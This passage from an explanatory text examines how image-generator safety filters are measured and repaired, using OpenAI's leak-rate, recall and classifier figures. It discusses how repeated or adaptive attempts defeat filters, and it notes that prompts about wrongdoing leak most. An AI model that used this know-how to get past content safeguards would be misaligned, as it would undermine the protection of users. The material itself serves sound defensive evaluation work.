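After a search has produced thousands of pictures, the developer summarizes the results in a few numbers that measure how well the safety stack held. The leak rate, which is the share of test prompts that end with a violating output shown to the user, is the closest to what users experience. It depends on both how often the generator draws something forbidden and how often the filters catch it, so two systems can have the same leak rate for different reasons. OpenAI's counts for Images 2.0 are a good example.

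### The Images 2.0 results

OpenAI generated 3,112 images from prompts designed to break its policy. A grader, the person or model that decides whether an output breaks the policy, judged 685 of them to be violations. OpenAI then calculated that the image layer would have caught 598 of these and the prompt layer 529, with many caught by both. Together, the layers would have caught 658 and missed 27.

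OpenAI ran the same test on thinking mode. The table splits the violating images in each mode into four groups, calculated from OpenAI's totals.

| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Violating images | 685 | 464 |
| Both layers caught | 469 | 173 |
| Only the image layer caught | 129 | 184 |
| Only the prompt layer caught | 60 | 49 |
| Neither layer caught | 27 | 58 |
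| Recall of the layers together | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Leak rate | 0.87% | 0.84% |

In live use, the generator never draws a request that the prompt layer refuses, so to measure the layers separately, a developer has to let it draw the picture anyway and check what each layer would have done. This produces more forbidden images than real use would. The 27 leaks in standard mode would have risen to 87 without the prompt layer and to 156 without the image layer.

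OpenAI also reports that 99.1% of the standard-mode images ended safely. Most of those were safe without any filtering, because 2,427 of the 3,112 images didn't break the policy. If OpenAI had added another 3,112 prompts that never produced a violation, the leak rate would have halved to 0.43% while recall stayed at 96.1%. A leak rate therefore means little without a description of the prompts. A service could reach a leak rate of zero by refusing every request, so developers also have to measure over-refusal, the refusal of requests that the policy allows.

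### Why thinking mode has lower recall but the same leak rate

The leak rate is the share of images that violate the policy multiplied by the share of those that the filters miss. It was 0.87% in standard mode (22.0% × 3.94%) and 0.84% in thinking mode (6.68% × 12.5%). The filters missed a much larger share of the violating images in thinking mode, but there were far fewer violating images.

OpenAI attributes the smaller number to training that taught the thinking model to turn adversarial requests into safe ones. It doesn't explain the lower recall, but the four groups suggest a reason. Scaled down to 3,112 images, thinking mode would have produced 208 violations instead of 685. The group that both layers caught would have shrunk from 469 to 78, while the group that neither caught would have barely changed, from 27 to 26. The training seems to have removed mainly the violations that were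 easy to recognise from the request, which the prompt layer would have stopped anyway. That would have left the filters with a harder set, so their recall would have fallen even if they were just as good as before.

The thinking model's training thus removed about 70% of the violating images but almost none of the leaks. The training would still help if a fault switched off both filters, because prompts like these would then produce a forbidden picture 6.7% of the time in thinking mode, compared with 22% in standard mode. To reduce leaks, however, a developer has to study the pictures that both layers missed, since a large reduction in other violating images can hide a lack of progress on those.

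### Whether the layers miss the same pictures

OpenAI's counts allow a rough test of whether the two layers' misses are unrelated. In standard mode, the image layer missed 87 of the 685 violating images and the prompt layer missed 156. If the misses were unrelated, the expected number of images that got past both would be

685 × (87/685) × (156/685) ≈ 20

OpenAI found 27 leaks. The same calculation for thinking mode, where the layers missed 107 and 242 out of 464, predicts 56 leaks, and OpenAI found 58. The most leaks possible were 87 in the first case and 107 in thinking mode, which would have happened if the image layer had missed only pictures that the prompt layer also missed. Both results are much closer to the numbers expected if the layers miss pictures independently.

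In standard mode, the prompt layer caught 69% of the pictures that the image layer missed, compared with 78% of the pictures that the image layer caught. In thinking mode the figures were 46% and 48%. So the prompt layer was only slightly weaker on the pictures that the image layer missed. The gap between 20 and 27 may be due to chance. If the layers were independent, a gap at least that large would still appear in roughly one test in fifteen.

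This is good news for the design, because the two layers seem to fail for mostly different reasons. But the result is an average over one collection of prompts. Suppose 20 of the 685 violating images came from one family of prompts, and both layers missed all 20. On the other 665 images, the layers would have missed 67 and 136, with seven missed by both. The totals would match those OpenAI published, but anyone who discovered that family would get through every time. A developer can check for this by sorting the leaks by kind of gap, which takes little time when there are only 27.

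### How far to trust 27 leaks

A test uses only a sample of the prompts the developer could have written, and another sample would have given a slightly different count. For standard mode, with 27 leaks in 3,112 attempts (0.87%), the usual 95% range is about 0.6% to 1.3%. For thinking mode (0.84%), it is about 0.65% to 1.1%, so the difference between the two leak rates could easily be due to chance. The difference in recall is much larger than sampling error would explain, with a range of about 94% to 97% for standard mode and 84% to 90% for thinking mode.

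These ranges assume that every attempt is independent, but in thinking mode the attempts clearly weren't. The first run of 3,112 prompts produced so few violating images that OpenAI ran the same prompts again to collect more. The total of 6,944 attempts isn't a multiple of 3,112, so some prompts must have counted more often than others. Repeating a prompt gives a better estimate of how that prompt behaves but no information about prompts outside the set. If results on the same prompt had a correlation of 0.3, the 6,944 attempts would provide about as much evidence as 5,100 independent ones, and the correct range would be somewhat wider.

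A test that finds no leaks needs the most careful interpretation. If the true leak rate is p, the chance of seeing no leaks in n independent attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, the upper limit on the leak rate at 95% confidence. After 30 attempts with no leaks, the true rate could still be about 10%. Even if none of the 3,112 images had leaked, the rate could still have been about 0.1%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.01%, a developer would need about 30,000 independent attempts without a leak.

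This matters for small categories. OpenAI reports that Images 2.5 showed users no violating images (0.00%) in response to OpenAI's prompts about extremism. The percentages in that category could come from a test with as few as 39 prompts. If OpenAI used only 39, the true leak rate could have been as high as 7%.

### What repetition does

At a leak rate of 0.87%, a single attempt will almost certainly fail. But the chance of at least one leak in n independent attempts is 1 − (1 − 0.0087)ⁿ, which is 8% for ten attempts and about 58% for a hundred. Around 80 attempts give an even chance, and about 340 give a 95% chance. A person could make 80 attempts in an evening, and a program could make them in minutes.

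Attempts are independent only if each one has a fresh chance of success, and an average leak rate doesn't show whether each one does. An average of 0.87% could mean that every prompt leaks 0.87% of the time, or that one prompt in a hundred leaks 87% of the time and the rest never leak. In the second case, a person who picked one prompt and repeated it a hundred times would nearly always get nothing. A person who tried a hundred different prompts would have about the same 58% chance of success, and would then have a prompt that works 87% of the time. The developer can distinguish these cases by running each successful prompt again, as the hospital's testers did with their circus performer. OpenAI must have some evidence on this from its repeated runs in thinking mode, but it published only the pooled totals.

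Blocked attempts also matter if the service suspends accounts for them. In standard mode, the filters caught about 24 violating images for every one they missed. If the service suspended an account after five blocks, the chance that a violating image would get through first would be 1 − (658/685)⁵, or about 18%. In thinking mode, the filters caught only seven for every one they missed, which raises the chance to 1 − (406/464)⁵, or about 49%. The attacker needs just as many attempts in both modes, but in thinking mode most attempts end with an acceptable picture and no block. A developer that counts only blocks when it looks for suspicious accounts would therefore notice these attackers later. Both percentages are upper limits, because the prompt layer may also have blocked requests that would have led to acceptable pictures, and OpenAI's counts leave those out.

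The formula also leaves out what real attackers learn as they go. Suppose an attacker learned enough from each failure to raise the chance of success by a tenth, so that 0.87% became 0.96%, then 1.05%, and so on. After 30 attempts, the chance of at least one leak would be about 77%, compared with 23% for an attacker who learned nothing. This rate of learning is invented, but even a modest rate makes a fixed leak rate a poor forecast. Rumman Chowdhury, the chief executive of Humane Intelligence, observes in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Rushes To Stop ChatGPT Creating Fake 'S\*\* Crime Scene' Images*, from June 2026, that better protections often lead to new methods of evading them. According to IBTimes UK, the UK's AI Security Institute reported in 2025 that it could override the safeguards of every AI system it had tested.

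OpenAI wrote the test prompts to be difficult, so the 0.87% leak rate can't be applied to every image a service produces. The size of the service still matters, though. People create 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). If only one request in 100,000 resembled the test prompts, a leak rate of 0.87% would mean roughly 350 forbidden images a week.

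Some evaluators include the number of attempts in the measure's name, which helps prevent misreading. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests on text models, reports the "chance of a break within one attempt" when attackers seek help with chemical or biological weapons. For chemical weapons, the figure in November 2026 was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one break after about 49 attempts on the OpenAI model and 12 on the Google one. Gray Swan includes attacks that run over several messages, so one attempt can be a whole conversation. In OpenAI's image test, an attempt is a single picture.

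### Who grades the graders

Every count so far depends on the grader. For Images 2.0, OpenAI used an automated grader that reasoned at length, and took the consensus of ten judgements on each picture. It doesn't say whether "consensus" means a majority or all ten, and the choice can change the results a great deal. If each judgement recognised a violation 90% of the time, independently of the others, a majority rule would count 99.8% of violations, but a rule requiring all ten to agree would count only 35%.

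Judgements by the same model aren't really independent, either. Repetition removes mistakes that the grader makes at random, such as overlooking a small detail one time in ten, but not mistakes that it makes every time, such as passing a foreign extremist symbol it has never learned to recognise.

Because leaks are rare, a few label errors can greatly change the leak rate. If the grader wrongly labeled 14 of the 685 images (2%) as harmful, the filters may well have been right to let them through, in which case 14 of the 27 reported leaks would not be real. A person should check every reported leak before the developer publishes the rate or changes a filter.

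Errors in the other direction are harder to find. The grader marked 2,427 standard-mode images as acceptable. Suppose 24 of them, about 1%, actually broke the policy. If the filters caught these as reliably as the others, about one more image would leak, and the leak rate would hardly change. But if the filters missed all 24 for the same reason that the grader did, the number of leaks would rise from 27 to 51 and the leak rate from 0.87% to 1.6%. When the grader and the filters miss the same kinds of images, the test therefore undercounts leaks where the filters are weakest. It also makes the layers look more independent than they are, because images that get past both the grader and every filter are left out of the calculation.

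The children's hospital could easily have this problem. If its image filter and grader both learned that clowns have red noses, a picture of white-faced Pierrot would pass the filter and the grader would record it as safe. A grader and a filter are most likely to miss the same content when they come from the same family of models or learned from the same labelled examples. OpenAI doesn't identify the grader, so readers can't judge how closely it is related to the image monitor.

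A developer can look for such errors by having people check a random sample of the images the grader accepted. If a person examines 300 of them and finds no violations, then by the rule of 3/n, probably fewer than 1% of the accepted images contain violations. Examining 300 images takes 50 minutes at ten seconds each. The sample has to come from the accepted images, because checking the rejected ones can only reveal false alarms.

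Simple agreement between a grader and a person is a misleading measure when violations are rare. Imagine that they each review 1,000 pictures and each find 50 violations, but only 25 of these are the same. They agree on 950 pictures, or 95%, although they disagree about half of what either considers a violation. Statisticians correct for this with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement that two people would reach by chance if they flagged pictures at the same rates. Here pₑ is 0.05² + 0.95², or 0.905, so kappa is about 0.47, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 would be no better than chance.

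The choice of grader can reverse a result. The two filters applied to Quaye and colleagues' expanded prompts would have led a developer to opposite conclusions about whether those prompts were more dangerous than the originals. The contest's human raters also agreed with participants far more often about sexual pictures than about stereotypes, so a developer should report a grader's agreement with human reviewers separately for each category.

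### Images 2.5 against Images 2.0

OpenAI changed its method when it tested Images 2.5 in September 2026. It ran the new model's two versions, Sunburst and Flare, on the same prompts as Images 2.0 and sorted the results into three outcomes.

| Model | Safe image | Unsafe generation blocked | Unsafe image shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images 2.5 Sunburst | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |
| Images 2.5 Flare | 79.4% | 19.2% | 1.41% |
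| Images 2.0 | 75.2% | 23.1% | 1.64% |

Sunburst's leak rate was a third lower than that of Images 2.0, but OpenAI found no statistically significant difference in the share of unsafe images shown, either overall or in any policy area. Both new versions did produce safe images significantly more often and need blocking significantly less often.

OpenAI used McNemar's test, which suits a comparison on identical prompts. It counts only the prompts on which one model failed and the other didn't. If the models were equally good, each of these would be like a coin toss. The results for sexual content show how little evidence a few leaks provide. The leak rate fell from 2.07% for Images 2.0 to 0.52% for Sunburst, and the smallest test that fits these percentages has 193 prompts, with four leaks for the old model and one for the new. At best, Sunburst fixed three of the four leaks and added none.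 Three coins all land on the same side a quarter of the time, so the result could easily be luck. A category of that size could not have shown a significant improvement even if Sunburst had fixed all four leaks, because the probability of such a one-sided result by chance would still have been 12.5%, well above the usual limit of 5%.

So Sunburst may well be safer, even though the difference was not statistically significant. A developer would need roughly 7,000 prompts per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall from 1.64% to 1.09% if each version were tested on different prompts. It would probably need fewer if both were tested on the same ones. OpenAI acknowledges that its policy labels may contain errors and that the varying sizes of its categories limit precision. It also made 60 comparisons without adjusting for their number, so about three could have looked significant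 by chance. Twelve comparisons were significant, which suggests that at least some of the changes are real.

The overall leak rate of 1.09% also averages over large differences between policy areas. For sexual content, Sunburst drew a safe picture in only 10.4% of cases, and the filters blocked nearly everything else. For violent and nonviolent wrongdoing, it drew a safe picture in 86.9% of cases, the filters blocked 10.2%, and 2.86% reached the user. So the filters let through more than a fifth of the unsafe pictures about wrongdoing, compared with fewer than one in a hundred of the sexual ones. The wrongdoing figure is imprecise, since it is probably based on seven leaks, but Images 2.0 had nearly the same weakness. A red team with extra time would do best to use it testing prompts about wrongdoing.

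### Figures from different tests

Images 2.0 had a leak rate of 0.87% in OpenAI's April test and 1.64% in its September test. Sampling error probably accounts for only part of the difference. OpenAI doesn't explain the change, but it may have written harder prompts, included more from the policy areas where its filters are weak, or changed the grader or the safeguards between tests. In September, the new model, Sunburst, leaked less than Images 2.0 on identical prompts, at 1.09%, but a reader who compared that figure with the April figure for Images 2.0 would conclude that Sunburst leaks more.

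The same caution applies to Images 2.6, which OpenAI released on 4 November 2026 and described in a separate system card. Any leak rate for it can be ranked against the earlier models' 1.09% and 1.64% only if those models were tested on the same prompts with the same grader.

Comparisons between companies are harder still, because each writes its own policy as well as its own prompts. A picture that counts as a leak at one company may be acceptable at another. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) tried to solve this by testing seven models, including the image generators Nano Banana Pro and Seedream 4.5, under one protocol. It combined standard test sets with adversarial attacks, several languages and checks of compliance with rules. The researchers did this partly because inconsistent evaluation methods had made it unclear whether models were becoming safer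 as they became more capable. They found that safety varied sharply from model to model. A common protocol lets researchers rank models, but only by that protocol's definition of a violation. A company choosing an image generator for a children's hospital would still have to run its own prompts for subjects the protocol doesn't treat as violations, such as clowns.

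## Repairing the filters

A scored test gives the developer a list of forbidden pictures that reached the user. The developer has to find out why each picture got through before they can block whole classes of similar inputs.

### Finding the fault

Every layer passed these pictures, but some had a better chance of catching them. At the invented children's hospital, the description of a red-nosed circus performer didn't mention a clown, but the picture plainly showed one, so the image filter is the better place to start repairs.

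The developer should then check that the rule itself is clear. If graders can't agree on whether a performer is a clown, no filter can learn the answer from them. According to OpenAI's *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025), the company developed GPT-4o's image generator with the help of a reasoning model that works from written safety rules, which it used to find ambiguities in those rules. A rule can also be clear but too broad. OpenAI had tried to keep all public figures out of DALL·E's pictures. For GPT-4o, it allowed adult public figures who hadn't opted out and blocked only harmful depictions, such as violent or erotic ones, partly so that people could use the images for satire and teaching.

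If the rule is sound, the scores of the missed pictures help locate the fault. Suppose most clowns score between 0.3 and 0.5 and almost nothing else does. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 would then catch most of them and wrongly block few other pictures. If clowns score the same as jugglers and acrobats, no threshold can separate them, and the filter needs better training examples. But examples won't help if the filter's design keeps it from receiving the information it needs, for instance because it checks only the latest message or only the middle of a picture.

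When a filter reads a written policy, developers also benefit from separating what it recognised from how it applied the rule. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyShiftGuard*, separated the two when they built a test for image filters. Three AI models first described each picture as a list of facts, such as whether it showed a real weapon or a medical setting. Fixed rules then turned the facts into a verdict under each policy. The hospital could ask its own filter whether the picture contains a red nose. If the filter doesn't detect the nose, rewriting the policy won't help.

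### Quick repairs and deep ones

Adding words to a blocklist takes minutes and works best for names, which have few spellings. OpenAI extended its blocklist for public figures after early users of DALL·E 3 generated pictures of them. But a blocklist can't stop users from generating pictures of people they never name.

Moving a threshold is just as quick, but it affects every request. OpenAI accepted many false positives in a GPT-4o classifier that checks whether uploaded pictures contain photorealistic children, tuning it to treat ambiguous cases as children. In a test on nearly 4,000 images, the classifier recognised 97% of the photorealistic children, but a fifth of the images it put in that category didn't belong there. At launch the service refused to edit photorealistic pictures of children, so some young-looking adults would have been unable to edit pictures of themselves.

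New training data takes longer because people have to find and label it. *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* (2022) describes how OpenAI chose examples efficiently for the classifiers that removed violent and sexual pictures from that model's training data. To find misses, OpenAI trained hundreds of versions of a classifier on different parts of its labelled data and noted which forbidden pictures they tended to pass. It then searched hundreds of millions of pictures for similar-looking ones, which people labelled. To reduce false alarms, it also had people label pictures flagged at a threshold so low that most were harmless. A red team's findings could serve as starting points for the same search. But the classifier may learn the new examples without learning what they have in common.

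An output check catches a forbidden picture whatever wording produced it, but the computing used to generate that picture is wasted. When OpenAI tested DALL·E 3 on early users' prompts that were likely to produce pictures of public figures, the chat model refused 33.8% of them. The image system, which included a new output check, refused another 29.0% that the chat model had accepted.

Rewriting the prompt lets the service give the user a picture instead of a refusal, but the rewrite can remove too little or add too much. In one of OpenAI's examples, the chat model replaced LeBron James's name with "a professional basketball player", but the early generator could still draw public figures from such descriptions. When OpenAI had the chat model specify more diverse people, human citizens appeared in a picture of a kingdom of potatoes. Adding a second rewriting model raised the score for following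 OpenAI's rewriting guidelines from 64.0 to as much as 77.1, but OpenAI launched without that model, citing delay, performance and the user's experience.

The most fundamental repair is to retrain the generator so that it is less able or less likely to produce prohibited images. OpenAI compared two versions of an earlier generator, GLIDE, and found that the one trained on filtered data generally produced less explicit images when asked for explicit content. It had set its filters to remove nearly everything harmful, reasoning that it is much easier to teach a model something later than to make it forget. The filters removed about 5% of the training data, and most of what they removed broke no rule.

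Filtering the training data also skewed what the model learned. Captions containing "woman" became 14% less frequent, compared with 6% for "man", and requests for a chief executive produced almost only men. OpenAI corrected much of this by giving some of the remaining pictures more weight in training. If a second classifier estimated an 80% chance that a picture came from the unfiltered collection, OpenAI gave it a weight of 0.8/0.2, or 4, because filtering had made such pictures four times too rare. This reduced the changes for both words to about 1%. A developer that finds a gap in its filters a week before launch has no time to retrain the model this way, and the retrained model would still need filters for whatever it can draw.

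### Rebuilding the DALL·E 3 classifier

Because a prompt filter can't cover every visual synonym, developers began checking the pictures themselves. This requires a classifier that recognises forbidden content in any style and anywhere in the picture. Building one takes a lot of work, and the best-documented example is OpenAI's classifier for sexual images in DALL·E 3.

The classifier first uses CLIP, a model that OpenAI had trained to match pictures with captions, to convert the picture into a list of numbers. A small model then turns those numbers into a safety score. OpenAI kept CLIP frozen, meaning that training changed only the small model. This reduces the computation needed for training, but the small model can't use any detail that CLIP leaves out of the numbers.

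To train its image classifier, OpenAI needed many pictures labelled as sexual or not. It initially saved work by running each picture's prompt through a text classifier and giving the picture the same label. But prompts marked unsafe produced safe pictures often enough to harm the training. The opposite error matters more for visual synonyms, though OpenAI doesn't discuss it. If a visual synonym gets past the text classifier, the resulting picture enters the training data labelled as safe, and the image classifier learns to repeat the mistake.

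OpenAI cleaned the labels using a Microsoft service that scores how likely a picture is to be sexual. The service's own yes-or-no classifications weren't reliable enough, so OpenAI ranked the pictures by score, had people check 1,024 sampled from across the ranking, and used the results to choose a better threshold for relabelling the rest. This spared people from viewing the whole training set, but the new classifier could inherit errors from Microsoft's service.

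To train the classifier to detect small sexual areas, OpenAI took 100,000 harmless pictures and replaced a region covering 20% of each with a sexual picture. From these pictures alone, the classifier could have learned to detect the edges of pasted patches instead. OpenAI therefore made a second copy of each harmless picture with another harmless picture pasted in the same place, so that the two copies differed only in the content of the patch.

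Last, OpenAI changed which parts of a picture the finished classifier scored. It had been scoring only a square from the middle, which covers half of a picture twice as wide as it is tall. After the change, it scored three overlapping squares, one at each end and one in the middle, and used the highest score.

The table shows the effect of adding each change to the ones before it. The general set contains both sexual and acceptable pictures. The last column covers 64 sexual pictures that were hard to recognise, many of them because the sexual part was small.

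| Change | Recall, general set | False positive rate, general set | Recall, early users' pictures | Hard pictures caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting classifier | 88.9% | 22.3% | 73.5% | 1 of 64 (1.6%) |
| Better training settings | 87.6% | 16.9% | 83.0% | 7 (10.9%) |
| Cleaned labels | 87.4% | 9.6% | 89.8% | 24 (37.5%) |
| More cleaned data | 88.2% | 10.6% | 92.5% | 31 (48.4%) |
| Pasted patches | 88.1% | 10.4% | 92.5% | 41 (64.1%) |
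| Three squares | 88.1% | 10.4% | 93.9% | 50 (78.1%) |

On the general set, false positives fell by more than half while recall barely changed. Cleaning the labels helped most. It led the classifier to catch 17 more of the hard pictures and brought the largest drop in false positives, though OpenAI singles out the pasted patches for praise. The order of the changes also matters. The three squares helped the classifier catch nine more hard pictures at the end, but only one more when OpenAI tried them on the starting classifier, since looking at more of a picture is of little use if the classifier can't recognise what is there.

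The rise from 1.6% to 78.1% calls for caution because it was measured on only 64 pictures. With 50 caught, the true recall on similar pictures could be anywhere from about 67% to 87%. OpenAI doesn't explain how it chose the pictures, but a starting score of one in 64 suggests that it collected ones an earlier classifier had missed. Almost any different classifier would do better on such a set. The training also may not help with a small figure in the background, because the pasted patches weren't very small. A square patch covering 20% of a square picture is about 45% as wide as the picture.

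The false positive rate is also hard to interpret. Using the highest of three scores can only add false alarms, yet the rate on the general set didn't change. Perhaps those pictures were square, in which case the three squares would have been identical and the test couldn't have shown an increase. A 10.4% rate would be very high in ordinary use, blocking about one acceptable picture in ten, but the set may have contained many borderline pictures.

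OpenAI used AUC to measure how well its classifier's scores separated sexual from acceptable pictures. The starting classifier already scored 0.984 on a set named "redteam2", but only 0.637 on early users' pictures. The finished classifier scored 0.988 and 0.851 respectively. A developer that had checked only the red-team set would have seen almost no need for a repair. The benefit of the pasted patches also did not show up in AUC, which fell slightly on the general set even though the patches helped the classifier catch ten more hard pictures.

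### Steering a second attempt

For innocent requests that produce sexual pictures, such as the picnic scene, OpenAI added classifier guidance, which uses the filter to steer a second attempt. When the classifier flags the finished picture, the system runs the same prompt again, and this time the classifier influences each step in which the generator removes noise. In the standard form of the method, each step becomes

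new direction = usual direction − s × ∇ log p(sexual | picture)

where p is the classifier's estimate that the unfinished picture is sexual. The symbol ∇ stands for the change to the picture that would raise the logarithm of p fastest, and s sets how strongly to push the other way. The prompt still pulls the picture towards a picnic, while the classifier pushes it away from nudity.

At launch, OpenAI reported a 0.7% rate of unintended sexual pictures. That rate is for the launch version as a whole, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from guidance. OpenAI planned to keep adjusting the thresholds to control the problem without making pictures worse.

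Guidance makes a false alarm less disruptive, since the user waits for a second picture instead of getting a refusal. But guidance never starts if the classifier fails to flag the first picture. It could also produce a second picture that gets a lower score from the classifier but still looks sexual to a person, so a separate classifier would be a better check on that picture. The method also relies on the generator working by removing noise. GPT-4o's image generator doesn't work that way, so OpenAI couldn't simply reuse the method.

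### Monitors that reason about the policy

By March 2025, OpenAI was checking GPT-4o's finished pictures with a reasoning monitor. OpenAI later used such monitors on requests too, and trained them to consider the user's intent. When a monitor reads the written policy, a repair may only require editing that policy. The hospital could add "including performers with painted faces and red noses" to its policy and use the new rule the same day.

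OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner, its internal version of gpt-oss-safeguard, by rewarding it for reaching the same judgements as human experts. After a launch, the company often starts with strict policies and a lot of computing power, then adjusts the policies as it learns about the real risks. Safety Reasoner can also run in the background while the user gets a response, which reduces waiting but may let some unsafe content appear before the system intervenes. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), written with ROOST, helps other developers write policies for the public version, which handles only text.

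OpenAI has published no test of an image filter before and after it switched to a reasoning monitor, and its closest published figures are for text. In OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025), Safety Reasoner matched the correct labels on 52.2% of items in an internal test, compared with 43.2% for the general reasoning model GPT-5. A model got credit for an item only if it was right under several policies at once. With five policies and independent errors, a model that was right 88% of the time on each would score about 53%. The result still shows that editing a policy doesn't guarantee the intended verdict.

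Outside tests on pictures support this. Song and colleagues showed models the same picture under two policies that required opposite verdicts, and gave credit only when a model got both right. Llama Guard 4, a widely used safety filter, succeeded on 1.6% of these pairs, GPT-5.4 on 45.5% and Gemini 3 Flash on 50.6%. Newer models may do better. A small filter that the researchers trained on such pairs reached 72.1%. On individual verdicts under unfamiliar policies, however, it was right 70% of the time, compared with 78% for Gemini and 90% for people. A developer that expects frequent policy changes might therefore prefer a general model such as Gemini, if it can accept the delay.

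Reasoning can slow a filter considerably. In the same tests, letting two Qwen models reason before they answered raised their accuracy by 7 and 10.5 percentage points, but increased the time per picture from about a tenth of a second to 13 and 20 seconds. Song and colleagues' own filters did better when trained to answer immediately. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, Na (2026) compared filters for chatbots that accept pictures. A filter that gave its verdict in one pass judged the chatbot's answers slightly better than a reasoning filter and was about 150 times as fast. The reasoning filter was better at judging users' requests, mainly when they consisted only of a picture. Na suspects that the picture encoders, which both filters kept frozen, explain the gap better than the reasoning does.

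Reasoning can also make the threshold less useful. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) compared an 8-billion-parameter text classifier trained with and without reasoning. Reasoning improved overall accuracy, but at a threshold that allowed only 1% false positives, recall was 13.8% with reasoning and 40.0% without. The reasoning model tended to become more certain of its verdict as it reasoned, even when the verdict was wrong. In one case, a similar model began by giving a safe request a 9% chance of being unsafe and ended at 99%. When right and wrong verdicts have equally high confidence, no threshold can separate them. Averaging the scores from both methods recovered much of the benefit of each. The experiment used small models and no pictures, so OpenAI's monitor may behave differently. Even so, before replacing an older classifier, a developer should measure the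 new one's recall at the false positive rate it can accept.

A filter's written reasoning can be unreliable evidence of why it made a mistake, even when it appears to explain the mistake. OpenAI warns that the reasoning can include made-up content that doesn't reflect the policy the model received. When Na had a reasoning filter produce its reasoning again from scratch, the verdict changed in only 2.5% of text cases and 7.8% of picture cases, which suggests that much of the reasoning came after the decision. A developer who rewrites the policy to address a reason the filter gave should test the change on pictures the filter hasn't already judged.

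Some newer filters keep the written policy but can run without the slow reasoning. *Shieldstral* (2026) presents a small model that takes a safety question and a text or picture, and returns a single score in one pass. Developers can reword the question and adjust the score threshold. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) describes a model that also accepts custom policies, with optional reasoning. It took 76 milliseconds on a test of pictures with text, compared with 118 for Llama Guard 4. Either model could serve as the fast first filter in front of a slower monitor.

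### Turning a bad request into a safe answer

A developer can also train the generating model to satisfy the acceptable part of a request. OpenAI calls this safe completion and introduced it for text in GPT-5. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) illustrates the problem this addresses by comparing two requests for the same technical details about setting off fireworks material from a distance. OpenAI's older o3 model refused the request that sounded malicious and fully answered the one that sounded like an engineering question. The neutral wording worked much like a visual synonym, because OpenAI had trained o3 to judge the request more than the answer.

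The new training judges the answer. One model scores its safety, s, and another its helpfulness, h, both from 0 to 1, and the reward is

r = h × s

A helpful answer that seriously breaks the policy gets no reward, because its safety score, s, is 0. A bare refusal is safe but might score only 0.1 for helpfulness. A safe alternative that partly meets the user's need might score 0.6, so training favours it. For an image generator, the same reward would favour responding to a request for a clown by drawing a juggler in ordinary clothes rather than refusing.

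In a controlled comparison on requests about illegal behaviour, human reviewers rated 90% of the answers from a model trained this way as safe, against 87% for a model trained to refuse. They found the new model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30%. The new model did slightly worse on openly malicious requests for illegal help, though Yuan and colleagues think its failures there were mostly milder. Failures after the new training also tended to be less serious on biological questions, where 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's, but those two models differed in more than their safety training.

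OpenAI used safe completion in the thinking mode of Images 2.0, which drew far fewer forbidden pictures than standard mode, but forbidden pictures still got through about as often. For images, then, the published evidence supports using safe completion alongside the filters, not in place of them. A refusal makes it clear that the service has blocked something, but a user who gets an altered picture may think that the model misunderstood. OpenAI doesn't report how often thinking mode alters requests that the policy allows.

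## Retesting, the cost to legitimate users, and the decision to release

Developers need two tests before they can say that a repair worked. In a regression test, they rerun the inputs that got past the filter before. People who haven't seen the repair then try new inputs. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, also ask developers to verify that a fix doesn't introduce new problems. For a content filter, the most likely new problem is that it blocks legitimate requests.

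### Old failures and fresh inputs

Suppose testers for the children's hospital found 40 descriptions that got a clown past both filters. The developer retrains the image filter on the resulting pictures, then runs three sets of requests through the old and new versions.

| Requests | Old filter | Repaired filter |
|---|---|---|
| 40 old failures, ten trials each | 280 of 400 showed a clown | 4 of 400 |
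| 40 fresh descriptions, ten trials each | 150 of 400 showed a clown | 120 of 400 |
| 200 acceptable requests, one trial each | 4 refused | 30 refused |

The repair passes the regression test, cutting leaks from 70% to 1%, but on the fresh descriptions leaks fall only from 37.5% to 30%. Looking at the pictures, the developer finds that the filter has learned to spot red noses, so it still lets white-faced Pierrot through and now blocks Christmas reindeer. A developer that had retested only the old failures would have released a filter that leaked almost as much as before and annoyed far more people.

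The fresh testers should write all their descriptions before trying any of them. If they tried descriptions on the repaired filter and kept only the ones that got through, the set would contain only that filter's failures, and the comparison with the old version would be unfair. They need to know the policy and which attacker they represent, but not the earlier findings. A separate group can then attack the repaired filter knowing exactly what changed, because a real attacker may guess it.

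A fresh set of inputs is useful only once, because after the developer repairs the filter in response to it, those inputs become old failures too. A developer that expects three rounds of repair therefore needs three fresh sets and should arrange them at the start.

Saved conversations are also limited because replay software sends the tester's next message regardless of how the system has just replied. If the repaired chat model offers a juggler in reply to the second message, a saved third message about the clown's shoes may make no sense. The test then records a pass, although a person would have changed tactics and might have succeeded.

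New features also need new test inputs. OpenAI added animated GIFs to its image generator with Images 2.6 in November 2026. Testers can't use prompts written for still pictures to check whether a filter catches something that appears only in motion.

OpenAI's published results resemble regression tests more than tests against new attacks. For GPT-4o's image generator, OpenAI turned its outside testers' conversations into an automated test and used it to retest the safety stack. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), which covers a video generator, reports that the company adjusted prompt filters, blocklists and thresholds in response to red teamers' findings, then tested the safety stack on thousands of prompts gathered through red teaming. If these included the prompts behind the adjustments, the scores partly measure how well OpenAI fixed known failures. Neither product's system card gives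 results for new testers attacking the repaired filters.

### What stricter filters cost

In March 2025, OpenAI published safety and over-refusal scores side by side for GPT-4o's image generator, giving an unusually clear picture of how stricter safeguards affect legitimate users. It measured both first with only the filters around the image tool, which block prompts and finished pictures, and then with the chat model's own refusals added.

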